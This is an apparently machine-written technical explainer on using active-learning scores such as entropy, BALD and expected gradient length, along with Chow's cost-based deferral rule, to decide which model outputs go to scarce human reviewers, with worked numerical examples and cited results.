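# Using active learning acquisition criteria to route uncertain model outputs to human overseers

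## Choosing examples to label and choosing outputs to review

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which the learning algorithm selects the examples that a human will label. Labelling takes time and money, and some labels improve a model much more than others. Researchers have therefore devised scores, called acquisition criteria, to rank unlabelled examples by how much their labels would help training. Widely used criteria include entropy, which measures how spread out the model's predicted probabilities are; BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement), which is high when plausible versions of the model confidently disagree; and expected model change, an estimate of how much training on the example would change the model's parameters.

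Engineers can compute the same scores after a model is deployed. The people running it then face a problem that looks similar, because the model produces more outputs than anyone can check and someone has to choose which ones a human will review. Whether a score designed for choosing examples to label also works for choosing outputs to review depends on what the human's work is meant to achieve.

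### Two reasons to ask a human

Consider a company whose model answers factual questions from the public. It answers 10,000 questions a day, and a small team can check 200 of the answers. Some questions are plain, such as one about Marie Curie's country of birth. Others are less so, such as one about the most common type of rock in Earth's crust. (Both come from test sets that Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, used to study when language models err.)

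The team could use its checks to improve the model. The usual procedure is pool-based active learning, which Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, describes as a cycle. The developers start with a small labelled set and a large pool of unlabelled examples. They train a model on the labelled set, score the pool with an acquisition criterion, and have a human label the highest-scoring examples. They then add those examples to the labelled set and repeat the cycle. In a toy case with 400 points from two overlapping groups, a classifier reached an accuracy of 0.7 when trained on 30 randomly chosen points and 0.9 when trained on 30 points chosen because the model was least certain about them. The gap was smaller on real text. After 30 labels, a model that sorted newsgroup posts into baseball and hockey reached 0.73 with random selection and 0.81 with uncertainty-based selection.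 In both cases, the purpose of the labelling was to improve accuracy on examples that nobody had labelled.

Alternatively, the team could use its checks to review the model's answers. Deferral means sending an input or output to a human reviewer instead of letting the model's answer stand. The benefit is a better answer now for the person who asked. In *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) list deferral to a human alongside other uses of an uncertainty estimate, such as giving no answer or handing the case to another model. They note that, unlike with a second model, developers must take the human expert as given, inconsistencies included, and can ask for only a limited number of predictions.

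A question can be worth reviewing but not worth labelling, or the reverse. Suppose a user sends a garbled question about a bus timetable that no longer exists. The model's answer is probably wrong, so a reviewer could help that user, but the label would teach the model almost nothing about the other 9,999 questions. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that active learning has little use for outliers, because their labels do not improve the model, whereas a system that withholds doubtful predictions needs to find them. Conversely, the model may be slightly unreliable on a large family of similar questions. Labelling one of them can then improve thousands of later answers, even if the model's answer to that question is very likely right.

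The tasks also differ in timing. In pool-based learning, the criterion ranks the whole pool before anyone labels anything. A live service has to decide whether to send each answer for review as it arrives. This is closer to what Settles calls stream-based selective sampling, where examples arrive one at a time and the system compares each score with a threshold.

Still, the two jobs overlap. Hendrickx and colleagues suggest asking for labels on the cases a deployed model has declined to answer, so that one check both corrects an answer and supplies a training example. This is much of the appeal of using one score for both jobs.

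### Scalable oversight

In AI safety, the problem of scarce human checking is called scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives two current definitions of the term. Amodei and colleagues (2016) define it as the problem of using limited human oversight effectively to align the training of AI models. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires.

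The earlier definition concerns scarce attention and the later one limited judgement, and the question-answering team can face both problems. It leaves 9,800 answers a day unread, and a reviewer who does read an answer about organic chemistry may be unable to tell whether it is right. Bowman and colleagues measured the problem of limited judgement on multiple-choice questions, many of them from specialised exams. Four of their five participants averaged 57% without help. The researchers left out the fifth, who scored 84%, because the experiment needed people who lacked some of the model's knowledge. When the participants talked the questions over with an unreliable AI assistant, they were more accurate than either they or the assistant had been alone.

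Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output will overwhelm human oversight long before the output exceeds what experts can understand. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI already writes 75% or more of those companies' new code. A router, a rule that decides which outputs go to a reviewer, addresses volume but does not make reviewers more competent. *The Oversight Game* (2025), which models oversight as a game between a human and an AI agent, similarly distinguishes how to provide effective oversight from when to apply it, and routing concerns when to apply it.

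### Unfamiliar, ambiguous and confidently wrong

People may say a model is out of its depth when the input is unfamiliar, when the input is ambiguous, or when the model is wrong but shows no sign of doubt. A score can detect one of these problems and miss the others.

An unfamiliar input differs from the model's training data. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model trained mainly on English and used in a language with little written material. This uncertainty is epistemic, which means it comes from a lack of knowledge and more data could reduce it.

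An ambiguous input has more than one defensible answer. The question about rock is ambiguous because mafic rocks dominate the oceanic crust, while granite is the most common rock in the continental crust. Staliūnaitė and colleagues also use an ambiguous question about the name for mixing up the letters of a word, which could be "anagram" or "dyslexia". This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from ambiguity or noise in the task, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) points out that a model can have all the relevant knowledge and still produce varying answers.

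Hendrickx and colleagues illustrate the two terms with a coin that may be unfair. Before the first toss, an observer does not know the chance of heads, and this epistemic uncertainty shrinks with every toss. The outcome of the next toss remains uncertain however many tosses the observer has seen.

Ambiguous questions make uncertainty scores less useful for routing. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that a language model's error rate rose strongly with its uncertainty score on clear questions, but was about the same at low and high scores on ambiguous ones. A reviewer who receives the rock question because of its high score may find that the model's answer was acceptable. Ambiguous questions are also common, making up more than half of the natural queries in AmbigQA, a dataset built to study ambiguity, and about 16% of TriviaQA, which was not built for that purpose.

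A confident error is a wrong output to which the model gives a low uncertainty score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain that plausible falsehoods persist because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Simhi and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, showed that language models can give wrong answers with high certainty even on questions they are able to answer correctly, and that existing remedies had little effect on these errors. *HACK* (2025) treats them as a separate class from errors caused by missing or incorrect knowledge.

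Confident errors matter most here because a router that relies on the model's own score won't send them for review. A signal from outside the model may catch some of them. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) examined the 5% of answers with the lowest aleatoric uncertainty scores, which a router would normally let through without review. Even among these, disagreement with other models was significantly higher for wrong answers than for correct ones.

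In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) show that machine-learning researchers use "epistemic" and "aleatoric" for several different mathematical quantities. BALD often serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, but with finite data it only estimates how much uncertainty further data would remove, and the estimate can be far off. They propose defining uncertainty in terms of the decision at hand, as the loss one expects after choosing the best available action. Two people with the same beliefs should therefore measure uncertainty differently if they face different losses.

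### Chow's rule

The rule for deferring based on expected loss dates to 1970, when Chow published it for pattern-recognition systems that could decline to classify an input. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) state it in general form in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*. The system should give the answer with the lowest expected loss, unless abstaining would have a lower expected loss.

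Suppose that a check costs $5, that an uncorrected error costs the company $100, and that the reviewer is always right. (Real reviewers make mistakes, which changes the sum.) Let *p* be the chance that the model's answer is wrong. Letting the answer stand has an expected cost of *p* × $100. Deferring it costs $5 whatever the model said. Deferral is the cheaper option when

*p* × $100 > $5, that is, when *p* > $5 / $100 = 5%.

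The team should send an answer for review when its chance of error exceeds the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. Suppose a review costs $5 and an error costs $100. An answer with a 3% chance of error has an expected loss of $3 and should stand. At 8%, the expected loss is $8, so a review saves $3 on average. Even an answer that is 94% likely to be right should be reviewed. If a review cost $60, the team should never review a yes-or-no question, because the more likely answer is wrong at most half the time.

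The rule requires *p* to be the true chance of error. If a model's scores imply 2% where the real figure is 10%, the company keeps an answer with an expected cost of $10 to avoid a $5 check. Hendrickx and colleagues warn that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the probabilities are estimated from data, as they almost always are. But the estimates do not have to be exact everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. At a 5% threshold, mistaking a 20% chance of error for 40% does not change the decision.

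A team that can check only a fixed number of answers just needs a score that puts them in the right order. Franc and colleagues compared three aims: minimising total loss when each rejection carries a given penalty, keeping as many answers as possible without exceeding a set error rate, and minimising the error rate while keeping a given share of answers. All three lead to the same strategy of ranking cases by expected loss and rejecting those above a cutoff. If 1,500 answers lie above the 5% line and the team can check 200, it should take the 200 with the highest chance of error, assuming that all errors are equally serious.

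### Measuring how well a score ranks errors

One common measure of that order is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen wrong output above a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

For example, if ten answers are sorted from most to least uncertain and the first, third and eighth are wrong, pairing each wrong answer with each correct one gives 21 pairs. The first answer ranks above all seven correct ones, the third above six and the eighth above two. The uncertainty score ranks the wrong answer higher in 15 of the 21 pairs, an AUROC of about 0.71.

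AUROC can also measure how well a score detects something other than error. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested six uncertainty scores as detectors of ambiguous questions on AmbigQA, using the language model Llama-3.1-8B, and obtained AUROC values of 0.54 or 0.55. A reviewer therefore learns almost nothing from such a score about whether the problem lies in the question or the model.

The risk-coverage curve reflects the team's workload more closely. Coverage is the share of outputs that the system keeps, and risk is the error rate among them. The curve plots risk as the system defers more outputs, starting with the most uncertain. The curve for the ten answers above is as follows.

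| Answers deferred | Answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Error rate on answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 14% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The error rate among the remaining answers falls at first, then climbs because the one mistake left is a confident error. As the team removes the correct answers ranked above it, that mistake makes up a larger share of the remaining answers.

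Two scores with the same AUROC can lead a team to catch different numbers of errors. A score that ranked the three wrong answers second, fourth and sixth would also get 15 of 21 pairs right. A team with time for one check would catch an error with the original score and none with the alternative. With time for six checks, it would catch two errors with the original and all three with the alternative. For a team that reads 2% of the answers, performance at the top of the ranking matters far more than the average over all pairs.

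Both measures are based on the assumption that a good router finds wrong answers, and not everyone accepts this. There are three views on what a router should measure.

- **One score for both jobs:** the outputs whose labels would teach the model most are also the ones most worth a reviewer's time, so an acquisition criterion can serve as the router.
- **Chance of error:** a router should rank outputs by how likely they are to be wrong, whatever their labels would do for training.
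- **Benefit from review:** a router should defer an output when the expected result of handing it to the reviewer is better than that of letting the model continue, and by enough to justify the reviewer's time.

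## How entropy, BALD and expected model change are computed

Entropy, BALD and expected model change all start from the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers. To see how they differ, suppose the question-answering team has four versions of its model that fit the training data about equally well, and users send three yes-or-no questions.

- Question A has two readings, with yes correct on one and no on the other. All four versions give yes a probability of 50%.
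- Question B concerns a subject that hardly appears in the training data. Two versions give yes 95%, and the other two give it 5%.
- Question C is routine. All four versions give yes 95%.

The average of the four predictions is 50% yes for A, 50% for B and 95% for C.

### Entropy

If *p*ᵢ is the probability of answer *i*, then

entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where Σ stands for a sum over all the possible answers. The result is in bits. Entropy is 0 when one answer has all the probability, and 1 bit when two answers have half each.

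An engineer computes entropy by running the model once, multiplying each probability by its base-2 logarithm, adding the products and reversing the sign. If the model gives one class 95% and the other 5%, the entropy is 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32, or about 0.29 bits.

If the team has only one of the four versions, it gets 1 bit for A and 0.29 bits for both B and C. A single 95/5 prediction doesn't show whether an equally good version of the model would have given the opposite answer. If the team averages the four predictions before computing the entropy, A and B both score 1 bit and C scores 0.29, so averaging helps even if the team uses only entropy. *Vendi Information Gain for Active Learning and its Application to Ecology* (2025) recounts that on image data, selection scores computed from several sampled predictions outperformed the same scores computed from an ordinary network.

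With two possible answers, ranking questions by entropy gives the same order as ranking them by the model's own estimate of the chance that its preferred answer is wrong. Settles notes this equivalence. With more than two answers, the rankings can differ. Suppose a model splits its probability evenly between two answers on one question, and on another gives 60% to one answer and 10% to each of four others. The even split has an entropy of 1 bit and a 50% chance of error. The other prediction has a higher entropy, about 1.8 bits, but only a 40% chance of error. A team that wants to catch errors would check the even split first, but ranking by entropy would put it second.

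### BALD

BALD is the expected information that a label would give about the model's parameters. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár et al., 2011) introduced it for Bayesian models, which spread probability over all plausible parameter values instead of settling on one set. This probability distribution is called the posterior, and a useful label narrows it.

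In the example, the four versions stand in for the posterior. Before anyone labels question B, each version has a 25% chance of being the right one, so there are 2 bits of uncertainty about which is right. If a human answers yes, the two versions that favoured yes rise to 47.5% each and the other two fall to 2.5% each, which leaves 1.29 bits of uncertainty. A no reverses these changes, so either answer reduces the uncertainty by 0.71 bits. On A and C, all the versions made the same prediction, so a label can't change their relative probabilities and the information gain is zero.

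Computing the gain directly in this way is impractical for large models. The team would have to update the posterior once for every possible label of every question, or 20,000 times for 10,000 yes-or-no questions. It would also have to measure uncertainty over an enormous number of parameters. Houlsby and colleagues avoided both problems by turning the calculation around. The information that a label gives about the parameters equals the information that the parameters would give about the label, so

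BALD = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions.

The entropy of the average prediction is the total uncertainty about the answer. The average entropy of the individual predictions is the uncertainty that would remain if one knew which version of the model was right. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between versions.

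| Question | Predictions for yes | Entropy of the average (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | BALD (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 95%, 95%, 5%, 5% | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| C | 95%, 95%, 95%, 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

Unlike the entropy of the average prediction, BALD can distinguish B from A. But it gives A the lowest possible score, even though the answer to A has an even chance of being wrong by the model's own estimate. BALD is also zero for C, even if yes is the wrong answer and all the versions are confidently wrong.

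In query by committee, an older method that Settles describes, several models vote on each example and a human labels the ones on which they disagree most. In 1998, McCallum and Nigam proposed measuring disagreement as the average divergence of each model's prediction from the committee's consensus. Applied to the four versions, this measure is algebraically identical to the formula above. Settles reports that committees of two or three models have worked well in practice.

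An ordinary neural network has a single set of parameters, so the team needs a way to produce the versions. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017) used dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step. They left dropout on after training and ran each input through the network many times. Each run switched off a different random selection of units, and they treated its output as the prediction of one plausible model. To compute the BALD score, the team makes *T* such runs, averages the *T* predictions, takes the entropy of that average and subtracts the average of the *T* individual entropies.

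The alternative is an ensemble of separately trained networks. *Deep Ensemble Bayesian Active Learning* (2018) uses ensembles to address mode collapse in dropout, where the sampled models cluster around one explanation of the data and miss the others. If that happened on question B, all four samples might give yes 95%. BALD would fall from 0.71 to 0, and B would look exactly like C. Using too few samples can have the same effect. If one in ten plausible models gives a different answer from the rest, four models sampled at random will all agree about two times in three.

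How much the subtraction helps depends on how many inputs resemble A. Gal and colleagues compared the criteria on handwritten digits, starting with 20 labelled images and adding ten at a time. To reach a 5% error rate, the network needed 335 further images with BALD, 355 with entropy and 835 with random selection. With a simpler score, one minus the highest average probability, it needed 295. BALD had little advantage over entropy on this task. Houlsby and colleagues argue that the difference matters when labels are noisy, because entropy can then keep selecting inputs whose uncertainty no label will remove.

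BALD also scores each input separately. If the pool contains two near-copies of question B, both score 0.71, although labelling one makes a label for the other largely redundant. In *BatchBALD*, Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019) tripled a set of digits by adding slightly noisy copies and found that BALD then did worse than random selection. They fixed this by computing the information that a batch of labels would give together. This correction suits labelling better than review, because if the model has answered both copies wrongly, two users have wrong answers that need correcting.

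### Expected model change

Settles describes expected model change as a general strategy of choosing the example that would change the current model most if its label were known. The usual version measures this change by the length of the gradient, which gives the direction in which changing the parameters alters the loss on an example fastest, and how fast the loss changes in that direction. Training moves the parameters along the gradient, so a longer gradient means a larger update.

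The gradient depends on the label, which nobody knows yet. Expected gradient length therefore averages over the possible labels, with weights from the model's own prediction:

expected gradient length = Σ *p*(*y*) × length of the gradient if the label is *y*.

Settles's original formula takes the gradient over the whole training set plus the new example. But training normally stops when the gradient on the existing examples is close to zero, so nearly all of the total comes from the new example. An engineer can therefore compute only the new example's gradient.

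For question C, the engineer runs the model once, and it gives yes a probability of 95%. The engineer then supposes that yes is the correct label, computes the loss and works backwards through the network to obtain the gradient. This gradient is short because the model already gives yes a high probability. The engineer does the same for no and obtains a much longer gradient. The score is 0.95 times the short length plus 0.05 times the long one. The model's parameters do not change during this procedure.

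Expected model change has to average the lengths of the gradients, because the gradients themselves always average to zero under the model's own prediction. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) includes a proof of this. On question C, the gradient towards yes is nineteen times as likely as the gradient towards no and one nineteenth as long, so the two cancel.

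According to *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022), Settles and colleagues introduced the criterion in 2007, and researchers later applied it to sequence labelling and speech recognition. One variant for text classification uses only the gradients of the word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the network.

Many later papers square the gradient's length before averaging. Huang, Child and colleagues (2016) derived the squared version from a statistical argument in *Active Learning for Speech Recognition*. A model's loss on new data varies more when its parameters would vary more from one training sample to another, and training on examples with large squared gradients helps to estimate the parameters more precisely. The argument assumes a large training set and current parameters close to the true ones.

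Expected model change may select an outlier that changes the parameters a lot without improving accuracy. Settles and *Boosting Active Learning via Improving Test Performance* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) both point this out.

### The gradient of the last layer

For the last layer of a typical classifier, expected squared gradient length has a simple formula. The earlier layers turn the input into a feature vector *z*, which is a list of numbers. The last layer has a set of weights for each possible answer. It multiplies each set by *z* to get that answer's score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

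Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, give the gradient for each set of weights. If the label is *y*, the gradient for the weights of answer *y* is (*p*ᵧ − 1) × *z*. For every other answer *i*, it is *p*ᵢ × *z*. Squaring these and adding them up gives

squared length for label *y* = (Σ *p*ᵢ² + 1 − 2*p*ᵧ) × ‖*z*‖²,

where ‖*z*‖ is the length of the feature vector. The next step is to average over the labels, giving label *y* the weight *p*ᵧ. The terms Σ *p*ᵢ² and 1 are the same for every label, so averaging does not alter them. The term 2*p*ᵧ becomes 2Σ *p*ᵢ². Therefore

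expected squared length = (Σ *p*ᵢ² + 1 − 2Σ *p*ᵢ²) × ‖*z*‖² = (1 − Σ *p*ᵢ²) × ‖*z*‖².

The factor 1 − Σ *p*ᵢ² is the chance that two answers drawn at random from the prediction would differ. Like entropy, it is zero when the model is certain of one answer and highest when all answers are equally likely. With two possible answers and feature vectors of equal length, expected model change ranks questions in the same order as the entropy of a single prediction.

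If the feature vector has length 1, a single version of the model scores question A at 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. It scores both B and C at 1 − (0.9025 + 0.0025) = 0.095, whichever version the team uses, so the score doesn't reflect the versions' disagreement on B. Averaging the scores from all four versions doesn't fix this, because each version gives B 0.095.

The length of the feature vector can reverse a ranking. If C has a feature vector of length 3 and A one of length 1, C scores 0.095 × 9 = 0.855 and overtakes A at 0.5, although the model is still 95% sure about C and undecided about A. With the squared version, C overtakes A once its feature vector is about 2.3 times as long. With Settles's original version, which does not square the lengths, it has to be about 5.3 times as long. At a length of 3, the two versions of the criterion therefore disagree about which question should come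 first. (Whether long gradients carry useful information about unfamiliar inputs is a matter for experiment.)

Ash and colleagues use a quicker approximation that treats the model's most probable answer as the correct label. They prove that this label gives the shortest last-layer gradient, so the approximation is a cautious estimate of the change. For C, the squared length is 0.005 if the label is yes and 1.805 if it is no. The approximation gives 0.005, well below the probability-weighted average of 0.095. Their method, BADGE, also uses the gradients' directions to select a varied batch.

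All these figures leave out the earlier layers, whose gradients add to the total squared length and can differ between two questions with the same probabilities and feature length.

### How gradient length relates to information gain

BALD requires several versions of the model and expected gradient length only one. Kirsch and Gal connect them by showing that, approximately,

2 × expected information gain ≤ expected squared gradient length + a constant.

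BALD measures expected information gain, here in nats instead of bits. Up to a constant that is the same for every input, the gradient score roughly bounds how much information a label could provide.

The derivation relies on several approximations. It assumes that the plausible parameter settings follow a Gaussian distribution around one central setting. A new label narrows this distribution by an amount that depends on the gradients. To average over the possible labels, Kirsch and Gal use the central setting's prediction, whereas an exact calculation would use the average prediction of all the plausible settings. They then keep only the diagonal entries of the matrices, which removes the interactions between parameters. Finally, they replace a logarithm with a linear upper bound, log *x* ≤ *x* − 1. The result is the expected squared gradient, summed over all parameters.

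Dropping the interactions and replacing the logarithm with a straight line can only raise the ceiling, and the line is close to the logarithm only when *x* is near 1. Assuming a single cluster and using the central prediction could introduce errors in either direction. Kirsch and Gal do not estimate the size of these errors, but they caution that a Gaussian can fit very poorly when data are scarce or the plausible settings form several clusters, and that the central prediction is probably a poor substitute in the cases that matter for active learning.

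Question B is such a case. The plausible versions of the model fall into two opposed groups on it, so a 95/5 prediction from one group is far from the 50/50 average. With equal feature lengths, the last-layer score sets the same ceiling for B and C, although a label is worth 0.71 bits on B and nothing on C. The ceiling is highest for A, where a label is also worth nothing, so a high gradient score does not guarantee a large gain.

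Kirsch and Gal also trained a network on 80 images of handwritten digits, then scored 1,000 others with BALD, computed from 100 dropout samples, and with approximations based on last-layer gradients. One approximation ranked the images almost as BALD did, with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. Unlike expected gradient length, which treats all parameters alike, this approximation gives more weight to changes in parameters whose values are uncertain. The agreement is encouraging for gradient methods that include this weighting, at least on a simple task where inputs like A are probably rare.

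### When the output is a long text

The formulas above require a sum over all possible labels. A yes-or-no question has only two, but a language model that writes 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 can produce about 10⁹⁴ different texts, which is too many to sum over. Labelling every pixel in an image has the same problem. Wang and colleagues calculate that an image of 688 by 688 pixels, with 19 possible classes for each pixel, has 19⁴⁷³³⁴⁴ possible labellings.

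Entropy is the easiest of the three to adapt to language models. A language model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each step, so an engineer can compute the entropy at each step and average it over the text. Huang and colleagues used this method for speech transcripts. But the average can hide an uncertain detail. If a 20-token answer contains one token with an entropy of 1 bit, such as a choice between two equally likely dates, and no uncertainty elsewhere, its average is 0.05 bits, while a one-token answer with the same uncertainty scores 1 bit.

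Another option is to estimate the entropy of the whole text by sampling several complete answers from the model and averaging their negative log probabilities. This treats every string as a separate label, so two answers that state the same fact in different words count as different.

BALD requires the same calculation across several versions of the model. An engineer can sample texts, compute the probability of each under every version, and compare the average entropy of the versions with the entropy of their combined prediction. Kirsch and colleagues had a similar problem when they scored batches, because the number of label combinations grows exponentially with batch size. They used every combination for roughly the first four images and then switched to 10,000 random samples.

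Sampling several answers from one language model cannot replace sampling several models. If one version answers question A four times, it may well produce two yeses and two noes. The answers disagree, but they all come from the same 50/50 prediction, and the BALD score for A is still zero. Repeated answers from one model measure its total uncertainty, but not how much of that uncertainty more training data would remove.

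To compute expected gradient length, Huang and colleagues used only the 100 most likely transcripts of each recording, which they found with beam search. Beam search extends the most promising partial transcripts at each step and drops the rest. They started with a model trained on 190 hours of transcribed speech and used the score to select recordings from another 1,700 hours. When they selected 20% of the new recordings, the word error rate was 11% lower than with random selection. Random selection needed about twice as many recordings to reach the same error rate.

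In Huang and colleagues' results, gradient scores appeared unrelated to entropy. With only two possible answers, by contrast, a last-layer gradient score ranks examples in the same order as entropy if their feature vectors have equal length. The recordings that scored high on gradient length but low on entropy were short clips of filler words or of silence with background noise. The researchers could not tell whether these clips were useless outliers or important for training. This matters to a team deciding what to review, because a clip of background noise gives a reviewer little to correct.

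For models that write one token at a time, the last-layer formula makes the enumeration unnecessary. Given the text so far, the gradient at each step averages to zero under the model's prediction, so the gradients of different steps do not reinforce or cancel one another on average. The expected squared length of the whole text's gradient is therefore the sum over the steps of (1 − Σ *p*ᵢ²) × ‖*z*‖², averaged over texts that the model might write. A handful of sampled texts is enough to estimate this. Since every uncertain step adds to the sum, long answers tend to score higher than short ones, and a team would have to decide whether it wants to favor long answers.

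Wang and colleagues avoid labels by treating the entropy of the prediction as the loss and measuring the length of its gradient. A network trained on 20,000 images selected this way reached 93.2% accuracy, compared with 91.2% for images selected with dropout. But the score is not a version of expected gradient length, and it can reverse the order. On question A, the entropy is at its maximum, so its gradient is zero. On C, with a feature vector of length 1, the last-layer gradient has a length of about 0.2. A router using this score would therefore send C, the routine question, for review before A, the ambiguous one.

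A team could also use the reviewer's verdict as the label. Reviewers often judge whether an answer is acceptable instead of writing the ideal text, so there are only two possible labels, however long the answer is. All three formulas are then easy to compute again, but the team needs a model that predicts whether a reviewer would accept the answer. The probability a language model assigns to its own wording is not a substitute for that prediction.

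## The case for using one score for both jobs

If the answers most worth checking were also the ones most worth labelling, a team with 200 checks a day would not have to divide them between correcting answers and training the model. The model would also learn from each correction, leaving fewer mistakes for later reviewers. The argument for using one score this way comes from the work of Houlsby, Gal and their colleagues on Bayesian active learning. They designed their criteria to choose training data, but their reasons for preferring BALD to entropy also apply to choosing answers for review.

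### Ignorance and noise

Suppose the team has time to check either A, the ambiguous question, or B, the unfamiliar one that divided the four versions of the model. On this view, the reviewer should get B, as BALD recommends. B has an answer that a reviewer can look up, whereas two careful reviewers might defend different answers to A. The label for B would also be more useful for training.

Houlsby and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data that included a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes. Selection by entropy did poorly on those data but matched BALD on many real data sets, which the researchers took as a sign that the real data contained little noise. BALD's advantage for a router would therefore depend on how many users ask questions like A.

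A medical example suggests that one ranking can serve both purposes. Gal and colleagues used 900 images of skin lesions, 173 of them malignant. They trained a network on 100 images and then used BALD to choose 100 more at a time. BALD found malignant lesions faster than random selection did. After four rounds, the network separated malignant from benign lesions better than one trained on every available image, perhaps because BALD had avoided near-identical images with contradictory labels. A doctor working through that ranking would have seen more cancers while producing better training data. But a malignant lesion is not necessarily one the network misclassified, and the experiment did not count how many of the selected images were misclassified. The test sets also had only 200 images each, and performance varied widely between them.

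### Labelling-induced abstention

*Learning with Labeling Induced Abstentions* (Amin, DeSalvo and Rostamizadeh, 2021) formalizes the double use of a human check. Its example is a video site that looks for videos that break its rules. When a human reviews a video, the site gains a training label and no longer needs the model's prediction for that video, so the model only has to be right about the videos that nobody reviews.

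The site chooses a predictor *h* and a requester *r*, where *r*(*x*) = 1 means that case *x* goes to a human and *r*(*x*) = 0 means that the model decides. It wants the pair that minimises

expected loss of *h*(*x*), given that *r*(*x*) = 0,

while sending at most a share ρ of all cases to humans. For the question-answering team, ρ is 2%. Ordinary active learning would also count the model's errors on the 200 questions that humans answer, although those errors do no harm.

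Labels arrive only for the cases that the model does not have to handle, so a team that reviews nothing but garbled questions learns little about how the model does on plain ones. Amin and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method that keeps to the limit ρ while it learns can match the speed of ordinary supervised learning. Matching that speed requires labels for a share of roughly ρ + η of the cases, where η is the best achievable error rate on the cases left to the model. If η is 5%, the team needs labels for about 7% of questions during training, or 700 a day instead of 200, up to a constant factor. Once training ends, it can go back to 200.

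Their algorithm, DPL-IWAL, starts with a set of candidate pairs, each with a predictor and a requester. It handles each new case as follows.

1. It picks the pair with the lowest estimated error on the cases that the pair would leave to the model. If that pair's requester selects the new case, a human labels it.
2. It works out how much the remaining pairs could differ in their loss on the case, and requests a label with a probability equal to the largest difference.
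3. It weights each label from step 2 by the inverse of that probability, so a case that had a one-in-ten chance of selection counts ten times. This keeps the error estimates from favouring the kinds of case it selects most often.
4. It discards the pairs whose estimated error is clearly higher than the lowest.

If neither of the first two steps requests a label, the model's answer stands.

With high probability, the chosen pair's error rate on the cases it keeps exceeds the best possible rate by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√*t*, where *t* is the number of cases seen. Four times as many cases halve the gap. The number of labels matches the theoretical minimum apart from smaller terms and a factor that reflects how much the good candidates disagree. (The guarantee assumes that humans label fewer than half the cases.)

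The theory supports using one check for both purposes more than using one score. Step 1 selects cases the model would probably get wrong, and step 2 selects cases that help choose between candidates. A label from step 1 enters the error estimates only if step 2 also selects that case. When the researchers replaced either step's selection rule with random selection, results on six data sets got worse.

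DPL-IWAL is impractical for large models, so Amin and colleagues also tried a simpler method with a single score:

score = (1 − estimated chance of a mistake) + distance of the model's probability from 50%.

Humans receive the cases with the lowest scores. A separate model estimates the chance of a mistake from how often the predictor got similar labelled examples wrong. The score is one minus that chance, plus the predictor's confidence minus 0.5. If the predictor's confidence is 95% but the estimated chance of a mistake is 80%, the score is 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.65. That case goes to a human before one with 55% confidence and a 30% chance of a mistake, which scores 0.7 + 0.05 = 0.75.

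The researchers tested the score on ten yes-or-no tasks. In each, the system processed 20,000 examples, sent 20% of them to humans and classified the rest. The average numbers of mistakes on four of the tasks were as follows.

| Data set | Estimated chance of a mistake alone | Distance from 50% alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ijcnn | 654 | 420 | 310 |
| skin | 61 | 662 | 36 |
| MNIST | 1,489 | 1,032 | 958 |
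| HIGGS | 5,862 | 5,500 | 5,689 |

With two possible answers, distance from 50% ranks cases the same way entropy does. Used alone, it beat the mistake estimate on eight of the ten tasks, which is good evidence that an acquisition criterion can route cases. Combining the two scores did better still on eight tasks. Distance from 50% was hard to beat on HIGGS, where most errors were close to 50%. On cod-rna, many errors were far from 50%, and the combined score did better. The combined score therefore served both jobs, but half of it was a direct estimate of the chance of error.

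### Inference set design

A related argument holds that labelling hard cases helps even when it barely improves the model. Neporozhnii, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Biological Data Acquisition Through Inference Set Design*, consider a drug company that wants a result for every compound in a fixed library. The company tests some compounds in the laboratory and lets a model predict the rest, which form the inference set. The accuracy of the whole system is

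(compounds tested + correct predictions for the others) / all compounds.

If the company tests the compounds that are hardest to predict, the model is left with the easy ones. Neporozhnii and colleagues mostly selected compounds by least confidence, which is one minus the model's highest probability.

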